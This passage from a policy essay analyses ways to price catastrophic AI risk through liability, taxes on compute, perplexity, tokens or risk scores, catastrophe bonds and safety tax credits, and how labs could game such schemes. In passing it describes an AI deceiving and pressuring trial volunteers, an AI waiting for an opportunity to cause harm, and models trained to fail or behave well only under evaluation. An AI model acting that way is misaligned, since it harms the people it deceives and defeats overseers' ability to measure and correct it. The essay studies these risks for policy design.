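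In Weil's main example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system has trouble finding volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. But the company had released a system that would deceive people to reach its goal, and the company couldn't have been sure that this would do no worse than make a few hundred patients sick. Under Weil's proposal, the court would estimate the risk of far worse harm and add an amount for it to the award.

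This has an advantage over a tax, because a court that examines a system after it has failed knows more about it than a tax office did before its release. Weil, a former advocate of carbon taxes, told AXRP that a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while two AI systems of the same size can differ greatly in danger.

Near misses would have to be very common for punitive damages to cover the largest catastrophes. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if there are 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but if there are only ten, the limit is ten times that loss. With the $10 billion insurance limit, 1,000 near misses per catastrophe would cover $10 trillion in harm, or one million deaths. Covering the deaths of all 340 million Americans would take 340,000 near misses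 per catastrophe. Even if courts could take a $1 trillion firm's entire value each time, it would take 3,400.

So the proposal could do a lot about disasters that kill thousands of people, and perhaps millions, but it probably can't make a developer bear the full cost of an extinction risk. Weil accepts that the proposal would work badly if near misses were rare, and suggests that governments might then need to approve models before release. Near misses could be rare for the most worrying systems in particular, because an AI capable enough to wait for a good opportunity might cause no trouble until it was too late to sue.

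Developers could also prevent the near misses without removing the danger. A lab might train its model to avoid the small deceptions that lead to lawsuits but leave the underlying problem alone. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal, Weil replied that punitive damages should be higher when preventing the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large one. That is the right principle, but a jury would need to understand the system very well to apply it.

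A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil thinks large errors are acceptable as long as they average out, because developers respond to the average award they expect. This would be true if developers could pay any award, but a firm can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose the right award is $800 billion and juries are equally likely to award $200 billion or $1.4 trillion. A firm worth $1 trillion would pay either $200 billion or $1 trillion, which averages $600 billion and is too low.

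US law would have to change as well. Courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make this change. Scholars also disagree about the direction of reform. Weil wants to expand punitive damages, while Trout and colleagues note that limiting or barring them would make AI liability easier to insure.

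### A tax that stops a release

A lab that expected to earn $10 billion from a model would not release it if the tax were $340 billion. The tax would in effect ban the model until the lab made it safer, reducing the added risk to below about three in a million, where the tax would be less than $10 billion. A lab expecting to earn $100 billion would release its model at about 30 in a million. The full tax therefore limits risk, but it allows more risk for more profitable models.

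This is roughly what the tax should do. If a model would do $340 billion of expected harm and earn $10 billion, the lab should wait. But a lab's profit can be much smaller than a model's value to the public. A model that helped to cure several major diseases might be worth more than $340 billion to patients while earning its developer far less, and the tax would keep it off the market. The government could pay developers separately for such benefits, but it would then have to estimate those too.

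The government would also have to collect the tax before the release. A developer billed afterward could go bankrupt with most of the $340 billion unpaid, just as it could after losing a lawsuit.

### A tax far below the right rate

Legislators are unlikely to pass a tax of hundreds of billions of dollars on a single model, but a much lower tax can still help. In the earlier example of a developer choosing how much oversight to buy, total harm fell from 144 to 13.5 and net social value rose from −72 to about 10 when the tax equaled the harm. A tax at one-tenth of that rate would cut harm to about 120 and raise net value to about −50, which is over a quarter of the gain from the full tax. A tax at half the full rate would achieve about 86 percent of the gain.

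The first increments of the tax do the most good because they lead developers to take the cheapest precautions and discourage the uses that buyers value least. In that example, a developer can buy oversight in amounts as small as it likes, but some of the most important decisions about frontier AI, such as whether to postpone a release, cannot be made in small steps.

If the government charged only 1 percent of the right rate on the model that should owe $340 billion, the lab would owe $3.4 billion. A $50 million test that cuts the risk by a tenth would save the lab $340 million in tax, so the lab would run it. A six-month delay that costs $20 billion and removes nine-tenths of the risk would save only about $3 billion, so the lab would release on time. At the full rate, the delay would save $306 billion, and the lab would wait. A low tax can therefore be enough to make a lab do a good deal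 of testing but not enough to make it delay a release.

This assumes that the tax falls when the risk falls. A flat fee of $3.4 billion per model would raise money, but a lab would owe the same amount whether or not it ran the test. A low tax could also do harm if it replaced a stronger measure. Weil warned on AXRP that judges sometimes read new safety regulations as overriding the right to sue, and recommended that legislators add a clause ruling this out. A tax law would need the same clause, or a developer might argue that it owed nothing more after paying 1 percent of the expected harm.

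## Can anyone measure the risk well enough to tax it?

Nobody can yet measure an AI model's catastrophic risk precisely enough to set a tax equal to the expected harm. A government could use its own rough estimate, but the developer may sincerely believe the risk is much lower. That disagreement can keep the tax from working even when the government's estimate is right.

### A developer who disagrees with the regulator

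*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models such a disagreement. A developer can sell an AI system it has built in two periods. In the first, it can sell to everyone or only to a small group, as a test. The larger the group, the more likely the test is to show something about how harmful the system is. Everyone sees the result, and in the second period the developer either releases the system to the whole population or withdraws it.

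Each user of the system causes a little harm to everybody, including the developer. The developer can charge users the full value of the system but counts only its own share of the harm. It is also more optimistic than the rest of society, and neither side can persuade the other.

Suppose a licence is worth $100 to its buyer and the harm to the public is either zero or $300 per licence. Society thinks the two cases are equally likely, so it expects $150 of harm and wants the developer to hold back the release. The developer thinks the chance of harm is only 10 percent, so it expects $30 of harm and considers a release well worth it.

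An ex post charge would bill the developer $300 per licence if the harm occurred. The developer expects to pay $30 on average, so it releases the system. If it shared society's beliefs, it would expect to pay $150 and would not release it. The ex post charge therefore gives the right result only when the developer's beliefs match society's. A developer that was certain its system was harmless would ignore an ex post charge of any size.

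With an ex ante charge, the developer pays $150 per licence when it sells, whatever it believes, so it doesn't go ahead with a full release. Guerreiro and colleagues add a correction to this charge because the developer also underestimates the harm to itself. In a country of millions, that correction is a fraction of a cent per licence.

The test needs a much larger correction. In the example, the test is useful because it might bring good news, which would allow a full release worth $100 per licence. Society puts the chance of good news at 50% and the developer puts it at 90%, so the test is worth $50 per future licence to society and $90 to the developer, who therefore wants a larger test. If doubling the chance of learning the answer takes four times as many testers, the developer's test will be more than three times the right size, and the public will bear the harm from the extra testers.

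The regulator could correct this with a surcharge on larger tests, but the right surcharge depends on how optimistic the developer is. The regulator can't observe that, and it can't rely on the developer's word, because a developer that claimed to be more pessimistic would owe less. In the example, a developer that claimed to put the danger at 50 percent would owe no surcharge.

### Why testing with approval does better

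A regulator that doesn't know a developer's beliefs can't set a single tax rate per licence that suits every developer. A rate that leads a mildly optimistic developer to run the right test is too low for a very optimistic one. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a limit on the number of testers solves this problem. Developers that are more optimistic than society all want to run too large a test, so they all stop at the limit. The regulator then uses the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal.

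In the second period, a tax works as well as approval, but only because it has the same effect. The best rate is zero if the system is beneficial and the full price of a licence if it is harmful. A footnote and an appendix extend this to the first period with taxes that change abruptly with the size of the test. The government could take all of a developer's revenue unless the developer ran a test of exactly the right size, or pay a large enough subsidy to any developer that did. Such a tax is effectively a rule with a fine attached. The result therefore counts against a constant rate per licence, though for a different reason than Martin Weitzman's classic comparison of prices and quantities, which depends on firms' hidden costs.

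Testing with approval also still works when developers can't pay the full tax, because a limit on testers doesn't depend on ability to pay. If a developer's tax can't exceed its revenue for the period, an ex post tax fails even when beliefs match, and an ex ante tax can lead to too large a test.

Approval requires one less piece of hidden information than the tax does, but the regulator still needs a good estimate of the harm. In the example, a regulator that mistakenly expected $50 of harm instead of $150 would approve a system worth $100 to its users. Guerreiro and colleagues take society's beliefs as the standard and don't address how a regulator would arrive at them.

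The model also assumes that a developer can reverse the first release, after which the system does no further harm. That is reasonable for a chatbot that misleads voters, but not for a system that helps a tester design a pathogen or that somebody copies during the test. For dangers like these, the test could cause the catastrophe, so the regulator would want evidence before any outsider used the system. The model also assumes that test results are public, while a real lab could know far more about its tests than it told the regulator.

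### Why AI risk is not like carbon

A government could tax a risk proxy, a measurable quantity that roughly tracks risk, instead of estimating risk directly. Carbon taxes are simple partly because the damage is proportional to the quantity emitted, so a thousand similar drivers do about a thousand times the damage of one.

A commenter on an early proposal by Sammet and Wale for a tax on large AI models argued that the first company to train a more powerful model than any before it may add a lot of danger, while a company that later trains a similar model adds less. Suppose the first model at a new level adds 100 chances in a million of a catastrophe, and nine later models from other developers add one each, for a total of 109. If the total tax matched the total risk and all ten developers paid the same amount, each would pay for 10.9 chances in a million. The first would pay about 11 percent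 of what it should, and the others would pay about 11 times what they should.

The commenter suggested taxing only models above a moving threshold, such as 30 percent of the size of the leading model, and charging more the further a model is above that threshold. This would put more of the tax on the leaders. But a later model can be more dangerous than the first if its developer removes the safeguards or lets anyone download it. The government would also have to know what the leading model was, and labs have reasons to keep their best models secret.

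### Training compute

Sammet and Wale would base the tax on the amount of training data multiplied by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. This product is roughly proportional to the compute used in training. In their example, they set the rate so that ChatGPT would owe $1 billion, about 200 times the cost of its training run, while a small model that detects skin cancer would owe very little.

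Compute is a plausible proxy for risk because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and it is fairly easy to check because computer logs record how heavily chips are used. But the research group Epoch AI notes that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed for some dangerous ability halved every year, a compute tax of $1 billion on a model with that ability would fall to $125 million in three years. Developers would lower their tax by improving their software, which they already want to do, without reducing the danger.

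A tax that rises steeply with model size is especially vulnerable to such progress. Sammet and Wale imagine a tax of $1 trillion on a model just large enough to be dangerous, followed by a discovery that lets someone build an equally dangerous model at half the size. A proportional tax would fall to $500 billion, which would still stop the project. A steep one might fall by a factor of a million, to $1 million. The steep tax takes less from developers of harmless small models, but it works only if the government knows quite precisely at what size models become dangerous.

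Developers could also train in a country without the tax. Faivre and Cen raise the same concern about taxes on data centres' electricity and water, which utilities already meter. They ask whether the electricity used to run a search engine counts as AI use when the search results later become training data. A broad compute tax would also apply to large weather models and safety research.

### The dispute over perplexity

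AI companies are now arguing over a proxy of their own. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

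According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Under Pachocki's proposal, labs would adopt common limits and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called on labs to agree on such limits, with safeguards before each step up.

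OpenAI proposed a limit rather than a tax, but a tax would raise the same question of whether the measure tracks the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR who prefers loss to compute because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. If a developer trains a better model on the same chips, its loss falls, so a tax on low loss would rise but a tax on compute would not.

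Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Kaplan is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. The first drawback is that loss describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. It doesn't include reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good answers. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists these figures for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from an index that Anthropic uses:

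| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A tax on low loss would be the same for GPT-4o and o1 despite the large gap in their abilities. It would be highest for GPT-4.5, although o3 is the most capable of the four.

The second drawback Kaplan lists is that a lab can change its loss by changing how it arranges training or formats the test. The third is that labs under a limit on loss would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A tax on low loss would create the same incentive. Ordinary tax avoidance costs the government money, but this kind could also increase the risk the tax is meant to reduce.

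A competitor's objections deserve some suspicion, but other evidence supports the first one. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as they did for the best downloadable models overall (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). If that also holds for the leading labs' private models, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably slow progress less than that, because labs would work harder on every other way of improving their models.

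A lab could also make a model look worse without making it less useful. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity doesn't always favour the more accurate of two models, because it depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a 90 percent probability, for a loss of about 0.1 on that word. If the lab lowers that probability to 60 percent, the word is still the model's first choice, but the loss rises to about 0.5. An outside evaluator with access to the model could detect and undo a trick this crude. But as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out, each lab now measures itself on its own private code. Two labs' scores therefore can't be compared directly either, so taxing both at the same rate would make little sense.

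### Capability scores

A capability score measures what the finished model can do, so it includes the gains from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

Labs currently want high test scores because they attract customers, but a tax would give them a reason to want low ones. A lab could postpone the last stage of training until after the assessment, or train a model to fail questions on the subjects that the tax covered. The market would limit this kind of cheating for ordinary abilities, since a lab can't easily advertise a model's programming skill to customers while hiding it from the tax office. But few customers would pay for the most dangerous abilities, such as designing pathogens, so a lab would lose little by hiding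 them.

A capability score also doesn't measure how safely a lab uses its model. If the tax were based on that score, a lab that kept strict controls on a model that excels at diagnosing diseases would owe the same amount as a lab that ran an identical model with no controls.

### Tokens and revenue

Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and many developers charge customers by the token. A tax on tokens sold would track use, so it suits harms that grow with the number of users, as in the model of Guerreiro and colleagues. It suits catastrophic risk less well, because a few thousand tokens of help with a weapon add more risk than billions of tokens of translation. The tax would also make AI-assisted review more expensive, since a model that checks another model's work uses tokens too.

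A lab could most easily avoid the tax by keeping its most powerful system for its own research instead of selling it, even though a system that helps to build its successor may be among the riskiest. The government could tax internal use as well, but it would have to rely on the lab's own records. A developer could also switch to longer tokens, so that the same document contained fewer of them, or charge by the task.

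Revenue is easier to audit, because companies already keep accounts and pay taxes on what they earn, but it mostly tracks commercial success rather than risk. A lab that released a dangerous model for free would owe nothing on it, while a successful transcription service would owe the full tax. A company could also book its AI sales in a low-tax country, or bundle AI into a search engine or an office program, leaving the tax office to decide how much of the price was for AI. Defining which companies and activities count as AI is a persistent problem, according to Faivre and Cen.

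A flat charge on compute, tokens or revenue doesn't fall when a developer spends more on oversight. In the earlier example of a developer choosing oversight for each unit of AI work, such a charge would leave oversight at zero. The best rate would be 12 per unit, which would end the work and reduce its net value to society to zero. The tax on harm preserved 4.5 units of closely checked work and a net gain of about 10.1. A flat charge can raise money or discourage AI activity in general, but it can't make a developer that keeps operating more careful.

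### Risk scores from outside evaluators

Outside evaluators could score each developer on its models' dangerous abilities and its precautions. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a Catastrophic Risk Index of this kind and notes that organizations such as METR and Apollo Research have already developed some of the tests. Of these tax bases, only a risk score is designed to fall when a lab improves its oversight.

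To set the tax, evaluators would have to convert their findings into a dollar amount. If the government counts only American deaths, at $10 million each, a developer should owe $3.4 billion for a model that adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and $34 billion for one that adds a ten-in-a-million chance. Evaluators could perhaps tell which of two models was more dangerous, but nobody has shown that their tests can distinguish between those two probabilities. If the ranking were reliable, the government could still tax the developer of the riskier model more, though the size of the difference would be a political choice.

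A lab would also learn what evaluators look for. It could train a model to behave well in situations that resemble a test, or write excellent safety procedures and not follow them. A small lab doing harmless work might get a poor score because it couldn't afford the paperwork. Weil has warned that letting developers choose their own auditors creates a conflict of interest, and would require developers to buy liability insurance so that an insurer with its own money at stake assesses the risk. Government evaluators would avoid this conflict, but Faivre and Cen note that governments often struggle to compete with companies for AI experts.

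### Asking insurers to estimate the damage

Insurers usually estimate risk from records of past losses, but few such records exist for large AI accidents. EconoFact recounts a 2025 report that OpenAI couldn't buy as much insurance as it might need for lawsuits. Trout and colleagues think the industry could offer billions of dollars of ordinary AI insurance by 2030 if it coordinated, but they treat catastrophic risk separately.

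The US government already makes insurers estimate losses from disasters that haven't happened. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that it do the same for AI disasters. The precedent is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created after the attacks of September 2001. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers calculate what they and the government would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia and use malware to attack a cloud provider, whose service takes up to a week to recover.

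Most insurers with more than $10 million in premiums from the relevant business have to take part, and at least 90 percent respond. The exercise's estimates include over $240 billion for an attack on nuclear power plants. The program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. A rough AI version would therefore be cheap, and its scenarios could help officials find precautions they hadn't thought of.

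The exercise would, however, give the government only half of what it needs to set a tax, because insurers estimate the loss if the scenario happens, not the chance that it will. A $240 billion disaster justifies a tax of $240 million if a model adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of it, but only $2.4 million if the added chance is one in 100,000. Insurers' estimates may also miss uninsured losses.

A tax on total risk would also have to cover every scenario, but the exercise deals with one a year. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that current analysis is limited mainly because many possible catastrophes haven't been imagined, so nobody can assign them probabilities. It proposes that experts keep inventing and refining scenarios and combine them with estimates of the losses. This would leave fewer disasters unimagined, but no one could tell how many remained.

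Carpenter and colleagues also expect insurance to calm exaggerated fears, because insurers would give less weight to implausible catastrophes. That would make sense if insurers judged how plausible the scenarios were. But an exercise in which they estimate only losses could increase those fears, because the public would see an alarming figure without its probability.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply the missing probability, and they would have reason to estimate it carefully because they lose money if they get it wrong. A catastrophe bond, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes, pays investors a high return in most years but takes some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes bonds of this kind for AI. Each developer would pay its investors a base rate plus a surcharge based on its score on the Catastrophic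 Risk Index. The bonds could pay out after a court award, a measurable event such as an AI system gaining unauthorized resources, or industry losses above a set amount.

The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year. They would want compensation for that loss plus four to six times as much again for taking on a new and uncertain risk, so developers would pay 10 to 14 percent a year. If five labs each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. These figures are based on the article's own guess of 2 percent, not on market prices.

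If the bonds existed, their price would reflect both the probability of a disaster and whatever investors charged for uncertainty, so a government couldn't work out the probability from the price alone. At a price of 12 percent a year, the expected loss would be 4 percent if investors wanted an extra payment of twice the expected loss, and 1.7 percent if they wanted six times. Catastrophe bonds have historically paid roughly two to five times, so the same price could support quite different tax rates.

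According to *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, a failure to sell the bonds at plausible prices would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors could also stay away because they didn't trust the courts to decide what counted as an AI disaster, or because they didn't want to lose money on the bonds just as their shares in AI companies fell. The article acknowledges the second problem.

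The government would learn even less from the price about the largest catastrophes. Bondholders can't lose more than they invested, just as a firm can't pay more than it has, and $500 million covers only 50 deaths at $10 million each. The bond price could therefore reflect the chance of a moderately large accident, but the government would have to estimate for itself how often such an accident would become much worse.

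The difference between two labs' prices might be more useful for setting a tax than either price alone. If one lab had to pay 14 percent and another 10 percent for the same cover, investors would probably think the first was riskier, whatever they charged for uncertainty in general. But investors would get much of their information from the risk index, so their prices might mostly reflect the evaluators' scores instead of providing an independent check on them.

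## Can anyone tell real safety work from spending that only carries the label, and who would capture the subsidy?

A tax inspector can't tell from a lab's payroll, chip bills and list of tests how carefully its reviewers read or whether any of the tests could have found a serious problem. Such records make safety effort look much easier to measure than catastrophic risk, but a subsidy based only on them would pay a lab as much for careless work as for careful work.

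### Paying for what inspectors can count

Schools have a similar problem. When reformers proposed paying teachers for their students' test scores, opponents warned that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that the opponents could be right even if the test measures basic skills well and teachers respond strongly to the money.

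In their model, an employee divides attention among several tasks, and giving more to one makes it harder to give any to the others. The employer can pay a bonus only for what it can measure. The bonus makes the employee work harder at the measured task but draws attention away from the rest. If the unmeasured work is important enough, and the employee would do a reasonable amount of it for a flat wage, the employer does best to pay no bonus.

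Suppose ten reviewers at an AI lab work a total of 400 hours a week. They spend half their time reading records of what AI agents did and the other half following up on anything suspicious. They find one suspicious record for every ten hours of reading, and each takes another ten hours to resolve, so they resolve 20 a week. If a government starts paying the lab for each record read, the lab earns the most by having the reviewers spend all 400 hours reading. The official count of records read then doubles, but the team finds 40 suspicious records a week and resolves none of them.

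Paying for hours instead would cover both activities, but it would give the lab no reason to use those hours well. The lab could hire cheaper reviewers who don't understand the code they approve, or have good reviewers read routine customer chats while its riskiest agents ran unwatched.

An electricity meter can record how much compute AI reviewers use, but not how much they improve safety. If one AI reviewer misses 10 percent of dangerous actions, adding an equally good one that makes unrelated mistakes cuts the misses to 1 percent. Running the first reviewer again might only repeat its mistakes. Both options use about twice as much compute as a single reviewer, so a subsidy based on compute would be the same for both.

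The number of tests a lab runs is no better as a measure of real safety work. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Three separate abilities explain the results much better than a single one does. Two of the benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, largely reflect how strictly a model refuses requests, so a lab paid per test could run both and be paid twice for much the same information.

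Unlike a single teacher, a lab may be able to hire more people. If it can, it can read more records without giving up any follow-up work, and the subsidy may do no damage. The danger is greatest for work that only a few experienced researchers can do, because time they spend on subsidized tasks is taken from unsubsidized ones.

Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer can limit the damage by putting the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another. A government might similarly pay outside firms for each test and give fixed grants to researchers who investigate odd behaviour.

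An employer can also make the competing work less rewarding. At an AI lab, the competing work is building stronger models, so a charge on AI sales could shift some attention to safety, and no one would have to measure safety. But this would help only at labs that already wanted to do some safety work. A flat charge left oversight at zero in the earlier example of a developer with no such motive.

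### A subsidy that favours the dearer method

A subsidy can also change which method a lab uses. Suppose an inspector plants 100 errors in a batch of AI-written code. Human reviewers catch 90 of them for $1,000, while AI-assisted review catches 90 for $600. Without a subsidy, the lab would choose AI-assisted review.

Now the government pays half the cost of human hours and nothing towards AI-assisted review. (For simplicity, the AI-assisted method uses no hours that qualify.) Human review costs the lab only $500, so the lab switches to it. The review still catches only 90 errors. The lab saves $100 but the government spends $500, so the switch wastes $400.

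| Policy | Lab's cost, human review | Lab's cost, AI-assisted review | Lab's choice | Total cost to lab and government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | $1,000 | $600 | AI-assisted | $600 |
| 50 percent of human hours | $500 | $600 | Human | $1,000 |
| 50 percent of either method | $500 | $300 | AI-assisted | $600 |
| $5 per planted error caught | $550 | $150 | AI-assisted | $600 |

The lab switches to human review only if the subsidy is above 40 percent. At 25 percent, human review would still cost it $750, more than its current method. A low rate therefore does less harm here, but it achieves nothing, because the lab keeps using the method that doesn't qualify.

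Paying the same share of every method's cost removes the bias, but it requires a complete list of methods. AI oversight is changing quickly, and a law that named only reviewers' salaries and chips might leave out a better method invented two years later.

A government could still have a good reason to favour human reviewers. If AI reviewers tend to miss the errors that AI programmers tend to make, they could match people on planted errors but catch far fewer real ones. Making the planted errors more realistic would address this more directly than subsidizing hours of human review.

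### Paying for errors caught

Paying a lab $5 for each planted error it catches lets the lab choose the cheapest effective method, but it also rewards cheating, because the easiest way to catch every error is to flag everything.

Some existing safety tests can reward a model that doesn't distinguish safe behavior from unsafe behavior. In R-Judge, a benchmark for AI reviewers, a model reads 571 records of AI agents' actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a reviewer that calls every record unsafe scores 0.690, because 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe. Five of the 21 models tested in the paper scored lower, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

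A government can fix this by charging for false alarms. If it mixed 100 clean pieces of code with the 100 planted errors, paid $5 for each error flagged and took back $5 for each clean piece flagged, flagging everything would earn nothing. Wang and colleagues also calculated a score that gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records. The reviewer that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.5 on it, the same as random guessing.

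The lab could also learn what planted errors look like and train its reviewers to find those. Inspectors would have to keep inventing new errors and keep them secret. Even then, they might not think of the errors an AI system would make if it were trying to hide something.

Real errors would avoid that problem, but a lab paid for each one it caught would have a reason to make more. Something similar happened with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that chemical plants produce as waste when they make a refrigerant. Under a Kyoto Protocol scheme, plants in Russia earned carbon credits for destroying such waste gases, and the credits could be worth far more than the destruction cost. *Perverse Effects of Carbon Markets on HFC-23 and SF6 Abatement Projects in Russia* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) found that every project studied increased its waste gas to unprecedented levels once extra waste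 could earn extra credits.

The plants did destroy the gas, so an inspector who checked only the destruction would have found nothing wrong. An AI lab could similarly use a more error-prone coding agent and collect a payment for each bug its reviewers removed. The government could cap the number of fixes it pays for at the number of bugs in some earlier year. A cap like that works better for a chemical plant with steady output than for a lab whose AI systems might write ten times as much code the next year.

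### Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's tax credits

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a tax credit for developers' safety research and an incentive for customers to buy secure AI products. Developers whose systems proved unsafe would have to give back tax benefits, and the government would spend that money on public safety work.

The research credit is modeled on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a credit for research on rare diseases. Arbel points out that these companies already had plenty of money, and that the credit changed what they spent it on. Regulators approved hundreds of drugs for rare diseases over the following decades. Arbel thinks a safety credit could similarly influence where a research director sends the next team of engineers or cluster of chips. OpenAI, for example, publicly promised its safety team 20 percent of the company's compute but gave it only 1 to 2 percent,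 according to Arbel.

A drug for a rare disease is much easier to define than AI safety research, because a regulator can count the patients and check whether the drug works. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed a 2025 draft of the proposal, reports that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel accept this difference but don't want to wait for perfect measures. They would start with broad categories that an inspector can verify, such as alignment research, training staff in secure design, and testing systems against attacks, and narrow the categories as the field matures.

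Broad categories make it easier for an inspector to approve a claim, but they also make relabelling easier. *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists eight areas of eligible work, including research on how people and AI interact effectively. A company could describe much of its ordinary chatbot design that way.

Arbel calls the difficulty of separating safety work from capability work the most serious objection to the credit, and gives two answers. First, outsiders would attest to the work and audit it. Second, labs already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities, so Arbel argues that it would be irrational for them to build elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, especially when exposure would hurt their reputations.

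The argument about incentives is a good reason to doubt that labs would use the credit to do more capability research, but it doesn't rule out relabelling. A lab could keep its work the same, report $1 billion of ordinary product testing as safety research and, with a 25 percent credit, collect $250 million. The risk to its reputation would deter this only if an auditor could show that the testing was not safety work, and under a broad definition it might well qualify.

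The customers' credit depends on whether the product is certified rather than on what the developer spends, so a lab couldn't qualify by relabelling its payroll as safety work. Arbel's example is a 10 percent credit on each token a business buys from a certified system. Foreign developers would also have to meet the standard for their American customers to get the discount, as Korean appliance makers did when the United States subsidized efficient appliances.

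A 10 percent credit would affect a choice between similarly priced systems, but some price gaps are much larger. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, a commentary on AI regulation, lists prices of $10 per million input tokens for Anthropic's Fable 5 and $1.40 for GLM 5.2, a model that anyone can download. If only Fable 5 were certified, the credit would lower its price to $9, and a customer who cared mostly about price would still choose GLM 5.2.

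Customers would also have little reason to complain about a lenient certifier. They get the discount, and the developer gets the sale, whether or not the certificate reflects real safety work. The government pays for the credit, so it would itself have to check the certifier.

Taking back tax benefits after a failure would discourage relabelling only if failures were common. If a lab has a 1 percent chance of a failure that triggers repayment, its expected repayment on a false claim for $100 million is $1 million. Because repayment depends on whether an accident happens, a lab that did genuine research could lose its credit through bad luck while one that relabelled everything kept it. According to Narotzki, the 2025 draft added tax surcharges for preventable risks, which could be larger than the original credit. These surcharges are a form of tax on risk, and somebody would have to decide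 which risks were preventable.

### Work that is both safety research and product development

An honest lab and an expert inspector could still disagree about some subsidy claims, because the same research can make a product both safer and more useful. An AI reviewer that finds errors in another model's code could help catch sabotage. It would also give customers code with fewer bugs, and the lab could use its output to train a model to write better code. The entire cost of the project would go toward both safety research and product development.

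If a government refused to subsidize anything with commercial value, it would exclude much of the research on scalable oversight. If it subsidized everything with some safety value, it would pay for a large part of ordinary AI development and might also add to the danger. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that the ability that makes a model a good chemistry tutor also makes it more useful for causing harm. So oversight research that makes models more capable can both create new risks and help control existing ones.

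One partial solution is to pay only for results that the lab publishes. A lab that had only improved its product would hesitate to claim the subsidy if that meant giving the improvement to its competitors. The public would also gain knowledge that other labs could use, which is the better argument for a subsidy. But a lab can't safely publish everything, since details of how a model gets around its safeguards could help attackers.

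### Whether safety tests measure safety

Inspectors could also judge research by its results. The draft of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025) suggests using the industry's own benchmarks, along with detailed documentation, to tell real safety work from work that only looks like it. Safety benchmarks would help only if scores on them depended on safety work and not mainly on how capable the model was.

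Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this on models that are now old. They combined results from a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model. Then they checked whether models with higher capability scores also did better on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100 percent would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative one that more capable models tended to look less safe. These are some of the results for chat models:

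| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in scalable oversight experiments | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science; used in scalable oversight experiments | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 33.2% |
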